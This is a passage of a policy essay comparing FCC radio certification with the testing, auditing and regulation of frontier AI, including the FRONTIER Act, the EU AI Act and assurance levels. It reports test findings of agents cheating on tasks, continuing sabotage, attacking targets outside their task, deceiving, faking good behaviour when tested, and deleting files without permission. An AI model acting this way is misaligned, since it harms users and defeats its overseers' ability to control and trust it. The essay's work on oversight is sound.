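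The range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models may be luck, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is not. All the models faced the same scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps the details private so that developers can't train on them. A company choosing an agent can learn from these figures that some models are far more likely than others to cheat on tasks of this kind.

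The figures do not give the probability that an agent will cheat in real office work, because the 25 scenarios are not a random sample of that work. A model would score 4% if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. In the first case, the developer could probably find and fix the fault, but in the second, the model could cheat on any task.

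The test is also too small to support a strict limit. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, that would make 125 runs, and if a model never cheated, the result would show only that its cheating rate was below about 2.4%. The ranking of models also depends on which hazard is tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hostile instructions hidden in the material they read.

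Radio tests are narrow too. The laboratory measures one sample of the router on three channels, and regulators still learn something useful. Narrow tests of AI systems also catch failures before release. In one set of tests, AISI checked whether models would actively continue an attempt at sabotage. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. The 7% rate justifies an investigation, though the zero doesn't prove that Opus 4.7 is safe. The evidence for withholding approval from systems that fail is therefore stronger than the evidence for certifying the rest as safe.

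### When laboratories disagree

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gave opposite rankings of it and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when it faced a difficult or impossible task. Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. AISI simulated cybersecurity tests with some of Astra's safeguards turned off and looked for attacks on targets outside the task. Astra attacked such targets more often than Sol, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

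The two results can both be correct. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in an existing benchmark and hid a second answer in the surrounding test software. This tests only one way of overstepping a task, and the post argues that a model faking good behaviour could still pass many of OpenAI's published safety tests. AISI's scenarios offered different temptations, such as creating fake identities. Which model stays within its authorised task seems to depend on the test, much as whether American or European radio rules are stricter depends on the frequency. But engineers who disagree about a router can at least compare readings at the same frequency, such as 4,874 MHz.

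Shared methods would make such disagreements easier to resolve. ARC Prize now reports results from the standard and adapted set-ups separately, with labels, and publishes its testing software. AISI builds some of its simulations on Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic released, so others can examine the tool themselves. Sharing a tool removes one source of disagreement, but everyone who uses it will then miss whatever it fails to detect.

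Accredited radio laboratories also check their work by measuring the same device and comparing readings. Testers from several countries have tried something similar with AI, giving two agents the same tasks in eight languages and examining how well models worked as judges. To make such comparisons routine, laboratories would need a fixed reference model with fixed tools and settings. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the laboratory or the model. Developers regularly replace their models, so they would have to keep the tested version available for as long as anyone might need to repeat the measurement.

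## Who would test frontier AI systems, and what do laws and bills require?

American radio laboratories work under rules that the FCC sets for everyone, whereas people who test frontier AI systems mostly work under private agreements with the developer. Outsiders rarely see the terms of these agreements. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer can influence when a test takes place, what it covers and what the tester may publish.

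### Tests by the developer

Developers have complete access to their own models, training records and staff, and can test a model before anyone outside knows it exists. These tests sometimes stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

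Shelving a finished model is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do so is fairly good evidence that it takes its tests seriously. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what to do about the results. Outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI would have made the same decision if a rival had been about to overtake it. A European router manufacturer is also allowed to test its own product, but against limits that somebody else wrote.

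### Government institutes

The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, have relied on voluntary agreements for access to models. In August 2024 the American body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

These agreements can give a government more access than an ordinary customer gets. AISI ran its cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards turned off, which shows what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Government testers also don't depend on fees from the developer, and some can draw on classified knowledge of weapons. But under a voluntary agreement, an institute can't make a developer share a model or delay its release.

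### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had unusually deep access for a private evaluator when it assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

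The estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is based largely on the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Deep access gave METR enough data to show how large the uncertainty was, but did not remove it.

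Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they concealed. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of its reasoning, whereas the FCC's test reports are mostly public.

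The UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade asked for the full version. Anthropic declined, saying the redacted material could help other developers if it became public. The committee's chair replied in a letter dated 4 December that a company can withhold secrets from publication and still show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence (Byrne 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He asked for a copy by 11 December. His argument is good, because regulators routinely read confidential files. The FCC, for example, holds circuit diagrams that it does not publish.

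METR also reviewed Anthropic's own account of the same risk. In a public report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and called a speed-up of more than two plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

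The difference matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider who saw only the public report would have had no reason to suspect this.

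In an earlier and harsher review in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey about the use of models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish both reviews, which are also the best argument for not relying on a developer's own report.

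In October Anthropic began giving METR access close to that of an employee. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the six-person team has company hardware and desks and can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The report adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

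Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should be financially and operationally independent of it. METR, which took no payment, does well by this standard. Accenture is a harder case because it also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer, which can decline to invite it back.

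### Four levels of assurance

Testers with such different access can't offer the same confidence in their findings. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. The levels describe how much an auditor has checked rather than taken on trust, so a higher level does not mean a safer company.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor relies on | What it can still miss |
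|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through a programming interface, and mostly the company's own statements | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals, internal records, interviews, repeats of some company tests | Problems in systems it did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
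| AAL-3, high | Years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, a right to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections by several teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

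METR's work at Anthropic resembles AAL-2 in its length, its interviews and its use of internal data. But its scope was much narrower, because METR studied how fast research was moving rather than the whole company's safeguards.

The top two levels are not yet feasible, mainly because an auditor can't confirm that it has seen everything. A company might train a model it never mentions, or run a version with the safeguards removed. To rule this out, the auditor would need a complete record of how the company used its chips, which the company could not alter. Measuring computing use that precisely is technically difficult, so at lower levels auditors generally have to trust the company's figures.

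AAL-4 would also require hardware that can prove what it has run and physical tests of sample chips for tampering. Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements between the United States and China in which each side would assume the other might cheat. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

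A manufacturer can't hide part of a router's output from a radio laboratory's analyser, and the laboratory doesn't need to know what else the manufacturer has built. But a favourable test of an AI company's best-known product may reveal little about a stronger model that staff use internally, so the proposal covers whole companies as well as single models. It would also make an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true, for example because the company has relaxed a filter or given the model a new tool.

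### Who would check the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme to decide who may carry out these audits, with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. An auditor qualified in cybersecurity, for example, might not be competent to judge biological risks. Audits at AAL-2 and above would need an accredited lead auditor. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

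An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would oversee the auditors. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. It would combine roles that radio regulation divides between accreditation bodies and the FCC. Accreditation alone did not prevent the false reports from SLG-CPC.

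Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that could win business from mandatory audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. That is a reason to have someone else write the final standards, although it doesn't make the proposal wrong, and few people outside such organisations know the work well enough to design it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would make a system of this kind US law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), the bill splits off part of a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act.

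The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on larger developers. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time the model is released. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit of whether it follows that framework. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) for continuing assessment.

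A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to submit its proposed benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This would give IVOs a stronger incentive than most radio laboratories have, because they could be penalised for what happens after the test.

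The bill does not provide a numerical limit for the IVO to apply. It asks whether the developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. In symbols, the natural reading is:

B > p × L

Here B is the expected benefit, p the chance of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. A model with an expected benefit of $200 billion could pass with a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, since the expected loss is $100 billion. A model with a benefit of $50 billion and the same risk would fail. The permitted risk grows with the benefit, much as the FCC's relative limit grows with a transmitter's power. Two competent verifiers could easily differ by a factor of ten in their estimates of B and p.

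The definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. These figures describe the harm to be avoided but don't specify what a laboratory should measure or what reading would be too high.

A developer would not need the IVO's approval to release a model. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per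 violation per day.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the text gives no power to lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee vote in September and for added rules on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

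### Other American proposals

On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let evaluators work without a licence. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

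Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. He would let the government block risky training as well as risky releases. He also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor, though he opposes a general pause. The best models' time horizon currently takes more than 90 days to double.

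Two Senate bills come closer to testing before release. One would provide 45 days of access to a model before its release, which is long enough for an AAL-1 audit but too short for AAL-2. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release the most compute-intensive models without taking part. It would not set a score that a model has to reach.

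A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. Developers must say how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any. Another California bill, SB 813, was proposed in 2025 but did not become law that year. It would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits.

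Interest in compulsory audits has continued, and News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) lists California and dozens of countries among those that want them. But the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own new requirements for audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors' summary names SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as the targets. Obernolte argues that a single national system gives developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

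### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to radio law in form, because it also uses conformity assessment, harmonised standards, notified bodies and CE marks. These apply to high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mostly by use. For example, a system that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit is high-risk, and so are some AI components of products such as medical devices. A frontier model is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, but a company that builds a recruitment tool on one would have to meet the high-risk rules.

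For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration, without an outside laboratory. The main exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Their providers may assess their own systems if they fully apply harmonised standards, but otherwise they need a notified body. The rule for radio equipment is nearly the same. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, generally goes through the existing procedure for that product.

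The standards are late. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them by April 2025. Without standards, providers have to work out for themselves what the Act means by an "appropriate level" of accuracy or robustness. Radio manufacturers avoid a similar difficulty because EN 300 328 translates "effective and efficient" use of spectrum into figures in dBm.

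In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The rules for listed uses such as recruitment moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay gives the standards organisations time to finish their work, but also shows how much this kind of law depends on engineers first agreeing on methods.

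Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties and generally calls for independent external evaluators. Providers may rely on the code until a harmonised standard exists.

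The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market. No American agency has powers this strong over AI, but the Commission uses them on models already on the market and does not certify models beforehand.

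### How far this is from certifying a router

| | Who tests? | Who approves the tester? | Against what standard? | Can release be blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC certification | Accredited laboratory | FCC, after accreditation | Numerical emission limits | Yes, no sale without a certificate |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Nobody | Developer's own published framework | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer and outside auditor, plus a licensed IVO for the largest companies | Under Secretary, for IVOs only | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Only by a temporary order |
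| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | No general licence, though the Commission can appoint experts | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

None of these AI laws and bills sets a numerical limit on what a frontier model may do or produce, and none requires a certificate from an accredited laboratory before release. Most of the numbers in them are thresholds of computing power or money that determine whom the law covers.

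### Supporters, critics and the charge of capture

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act regard the lack of fixed numbers as an advantage. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that the bill sets one public standard and lets competing verifiers improve their methods, while the government can remove verifiers whose work fails in practice. Fathom is right that a test written into a statute would soon be useless, because AI benchmarks saturate quickly. OpenAI also supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

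Because each developer would choose its IVO, competition could tempt verifiers to be lenient. Test laboratories face the same temptation when radio manufacturers choose among them. The bill forbids the annual auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, but it allows the developer to pay the auditor for its services. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency. However, there are only a few very large developers, so an IVO that annoys one of them could lose much of its income at once. The bill requires GAO to report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent.

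Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. If nobody wrote down why a company released a model, an auditor who arrives a year later can't easily reconstruct the reasons.

A more basic objection is that auditors may have little to verify yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verification and auditing before the science is ready. AI companies rarely make standardised claims that a tester could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She therefore wants the evidence about risk to be public, so that standards can develop from it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party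 AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), likewise says evaluations are notoriously hard to design well, but it expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest.

Companies would probably resist that remedy, as Anthropic's redactions suggest. A regulator that read the evidence confidentially could make better decisions, but other researchers could not check or improve the method.

Some opponents suspect that the companies want regulation for their own benefit. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The accusation is usually that established companies welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford. It doesn't fit the FRONTIER Act well, because the annual audit applies only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and three audits at $1 million each would add about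 0.3% to that. A mandatory wait before using a stronger model would mainly slow the leaders, and their rivals might catch up.

Capture can also mean that an industry shapes its own supervision to be mild, and there is better evidence for that. Anthropic's leaked draft would have left evaluators unlicensed, made it hard for the government to block a model, and overridden some state laws. Most people with the skills to judge a frontier model have worked for an AI company or may want to. A regulator could reduce this risk by employing its own engineers, as the FCC does for products that have no settled test method, but it would have to compete with AI companies for the same people.

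## Would certification on the radio model work for frontier AI?

The certification regime for frontier AI described below is modeled on the FCC's rules, and no legislature has proposed it. It would work best for hosted systems, which run on the developer's computers, and for prohibited acts that a laboratory can test for repeatedly. It would work poorly for models that anyone can download and would miss much of what happens inside an AI company before a release.

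An earlier proposal, *Certified Safe* (2024), borrowed from aircraft certification instead. A developer would need the regulator's permission to begin a very large training run. During training, the two would agree on requirements and on experiments to test them, and the developer could release the model only after meeting every requirement. The radio version requires no permission before training, because the FCC doesn't supervise how a manufacturer designs a router.

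### The regime, step by step

The law would cover every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and every general-purpose model from a company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would catch small but capable models such as o1-mini, which a computing threshold alone would miss.

A short list of prohibited acts would take the place of the restricted bands. It might include giving usable instructions for a nerve agent, attacking computers without their owner's permission, and switching off the developer's monitoring. The same limits would apply to every system, however capable. Even the restricted bands allow a tiny emission, and no instrument could confirm zero. A ban on AI behaviour would likewise need a test with a defined passing result, such as no failures in 300,000 hostile requests.

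Other numerical limits would apply only where two laboratories testing the same version get results that agree within a stated margin. Caps on an agent's spending might qualify today, and so might limits on the rate of unauthorised actions in a fixed set of scenarios. A limit on time horizon would not, because the measurement is too uncertain for the strongest models. Aviation rules can be specific enough to require ten minutes of emergency lighting after an emergency landing. *Certified Safe* recommends specific requirements for AI too, but warns that they could miss important dangers while giving an illusion of safety. It suggests that early rules rely more on general principles.

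A developer could bring a model to market by declaring compliance itself if the model does no better than a certified one on the published tests and has no extra tools. Any other model would need to be tested by an accredited laboratory and approved by a separate certifier.

Where engineers have not settled on a test method, the certifier would consult the regulator, as the FCC's certifiers do for new technologies. Aviation regulators handle unusual designs by adding "special conditions" to the standard rules, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. Most frontier systems would need this kind of review at first, so the regulator would need many engineers from the start.

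The certificate would name one version of a model, together with its tools, its safeguards and the most computation it may use per request. A certificate that covered only the model would leave out the conditions that make it dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity because, "with the right tools and access", it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

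Changes would fall into classes, as they do for transmitters:

| Change | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Billing, page design and other software that cannot affect the model's answers or actions | Nothing |
| Small updates to the safeguards or surrounding software | Run a short standard test and keep the results |
| Further training of the same model | Repeat the affected tests before release |
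| A new tool, wider permissions or much more computation per request | Apply for a new certificate |

According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), the EU's code of practice already treats new tools and extra computation as reasons to update a safety report. But the provider decides whether a change is material, and many small changes can add up to a large one without any of them triggering a review. The regime would therefore compare each version with the one the laboratory tested, not with the previous version.

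After release, the certifier would open ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer and repeat some of the tests. Testing one account would reveal more than testing one router, because thousands of customers use the same version of a hosted model. But the developer can replace that version overnight. Brundage and colleagues recommend automatically monitoring the parts that change fastest and conducting new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. If the model failed a repeated test, the regulator could order the developer to correct the fault, restore a certified version or stop the service.

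### One model from approval to failure

Suppose a company called Alder has trained a model called Heron with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Both are invented, as are the test results. Alder wants to sell Heron as a programming assistant that edits a customer's files and runs code in a closed environment without internet access. One rule allows an agent to delete files without permission in at most 1% of a standard set of scenarios, and the laboratory must show compliance with 95% confidence.

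The laboratory runs 1,000 scenarios and finds two unauthorised deletions. At the required confidence, the true rate is below about 0.63%, so Heron passes. It also handles 300,000 hostile requests about chemical weapons without a failure. No settled test exists for whether Heron could break out of its closed environment, so the regulator asks specialists to spend two weeks trying to make it do so. They don't succeed, and the certifier approves Heron. The approval shows that Heron passed these tests with these tools. A better team with more time might have succeeded, and Heron may have behaved well because it recognised the tests.

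Three months later, Alder trains Heron further on legal documents to sell it to law firms. The laboratory repeats the deletion test and finds six deletions in 1,000 scenarios. That is 0.6%, but the true rate could be as high as 1.18%, so the result does not meet the rule. It also does not show that the extra training did harm, because a rise from two to six could easily be chance. The laboratory runs another 4,000 scenarios and finds 20 more deletions. With 26 in 5,000, the true rate is below about 0.72%, and the new version passes.

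The rules would have to fix the number of extra trials in advance, since a developer who could keep testing until the results looked good would sometimes get a bad system approved. The tests also come from programming work, so they reveal little about the mistakes that matter most to a law firm, such as sending a confidential file to the other side.

Alder then gives Heron a web browser. The model hasn't changed, but a new tool requires a new certificate. With the browser, Heron breaks into three of 40 well-defended practice systems. Without it, Heron had broken into none, but 40 attempts were too few to rule out a success rate of about 7%, so the laboratory can't be sure how much the browser added. The regulator approves the browser only for customers whose identity Alder has checked.

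If Alder later offered 20 optional tools, customers could combine them in over a million ways, and the laboratory would not know which combination to test.

Six months after the first approval, the certifier runs the deletion test through an ordinary account and finds 25 deletions in 1,000 scenarios. The true rate is almost certainly above 1.7%, so chance does not explain the failure. The certifier has the laboratory retest the originally approved version. If that version still deletes files in about 0.2% of scenarios, Alder has probably changed something since, or Heron behaves differently when it recognises the laboratory. If that version now fails too, the first test was probably at fault.

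In either case, the regulator can make Alder withdraw the failing version while the engineers investigate. Nobody can say how many customers have already lost files, because the scenarios are not a random sample of customers' work.

### Harm before anything is sold

Alder's certificate matters only once Heron goes on sale, and by then Alder's staff may have been using Heron for months. Kwon and Casper explain that developers often use internal versions that comply with any request, and that these systems may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. Customers and independent researchers find faults in products that are on sale, but they can't examine a system that never leaves the company.

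Radio law offers a partial answer, because section 302a forbids using a non-compliant device as well as selling one. An AI law could likewise require approval before a company uses a model internally. Deciding when use begins would be difficult, since a model may move gradually from experiments to daily work. The law could avoid this problem by requiring approval before the company gives a model a particular permission, such as starting a training run without a person's consent.

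Current laws and bills do not go this far. California and New York require large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines "extensively" or has a way to verify the summaries. The release ban in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not affect a model that stays inside the company. The EU's AI Act probably applies to systems used internally, but the detailed report on a model is due only when the developer places the model on the market.

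Some company policies go further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases, which are complete arguments backed by evidence, as an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.

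OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document on its legal duties, is narrower. It covers models released to outsiders and only some internal ones, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to halt development of a model that reaches its Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. European law requires such a policy, but Fortune describes OpenAI's own framework as a voluntary commitment.

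A regime that starts at the point of sale can't deal with this risk on its own. With disclosure, a regulator would at least know where to look. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. Someone would still have to check the reports. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at the plants they oversee, and an AI regulator would probably need to do something similar.

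### Recall and released models

A developer can stop a hosted system quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails, much as a 6 GHz router must eventually stop transmitting if it loses contact with its database. OpenAI gives the 35-second figure for its research systems, not for the service its customers use. The figure also excludes the time it takes to discover the problem, which may be much longer.

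Developers can't recall a model after publishing its weights (the numbers it learned in training), because anyone can copy the files and run them without the developer's knowledge. Withdrawing the certificate would stop law-abiding companies from offering the model, as the FCC's ban on use stops most people from running an illegal transmitter, but it would not stop a criminal who already has a copy.

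Foreign models pose a related problem, because customs officials can stop a shipment of routers at a port but not a download. American export rules, which generally don't cover software published without restrictions, don't fill this gap, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The memo concludes that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation.

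The regime could require a stricter test before a developer publishes a model's weights. The laboratory would remove the model's refusals and connect the best tools it could find before measuring what the model can do, because some users will make the same changes. But the result would be only as reliable as today's capability tests, and foreign developers could publish a similar model later.

A delay still has some value. AI Frontiers makes this point about export controls, which give a country time before its competitors catch up but can't keep a technology from spreading. A few months might give software companies time to repair flaws that a new model can find.

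### Benefits, small firms and false confidence

A cap on ability would also limit what people gain from AI. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) argues that this makes lasting restraint politically unrealistic. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses little that its citizens use, whereas limits on AI would affect medical diagnosis, drug discovery, weather forecasting and farming, so doctors and farmers would join AI companies in opposing them.

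This is a good argument against a general cap on ability, but the regime doesn't include one. It restricts particular acts, tools and customers, so Heron could keep improving at programming. Some benefits would still disappear. A safeguard strict enough to pass a test of 300,000 hostile requests will probably refuse some honest chemists' requests, and the identity check on Heron's browser will deter people who value their privacy.

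Certification might also favour large companies. If each test cost $300,000 and a developer needed 12 a year, the total of $3.6 million would be less than 0.4% of a $1 billion research budget. A start-up with $5 million to spend could not afford that, but it could build on a certified model instead, much as laptop makers use certified radio modules.

That works less well for AI because a model has no equivalent of the module's shielding, and the tools a start-up adds may be what makes the model dangerous. The start-up could use tools already listed on the certificate without further tests, but would need a new approval for any others.

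False assurance is harder to avoid. Koonin doubts that formal safety tests before release would work, because the risks are broad, people use models in many ways, and the technology changes quickly. Brundage and colleagues support outside audits but worry that they could become a "checkbox exercise". A customer who sees that Heron is certified may stop supervising it and end up worse off than without the certificate.

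The regulator could reduce this danger by refusing to call any system "safe". Heron's certificate could give the deletion rate, the date, the tools covered and the risks that nobody tested, and it could expire after six months. But many customers would probably ignore the details.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would focus regulation on the developer rather than its models. They compare frontier AI with banking. A drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a sound financial product dangerous overnight. Similarly, an AI company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Testing Heron would not detect either failure, or the danger of combining a capable agent with a weaker model that knows how to make biological weapons.

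They also point out that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would discourage developers from looking for them. The constructed regime has this weakness, because a developer that finds a new ability in an old model could lose the lighter route. Rewarding companies that report such findings might help, but it wouldn't remove the incentive not to look.

Entity-based regulation is clearly better than certification for risks inside the company. It is less helpful to a hospital choosing between two agents, because the hospital needs to know how each one behaves. If the law covered only companies spending over $1 billion, it would also miss a small firm that fine-tunes a published model for cyberattacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements may concern particular models, so a regulator could supervise the largest companies as a whole and certify their products for a few well-tested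 behaviours.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

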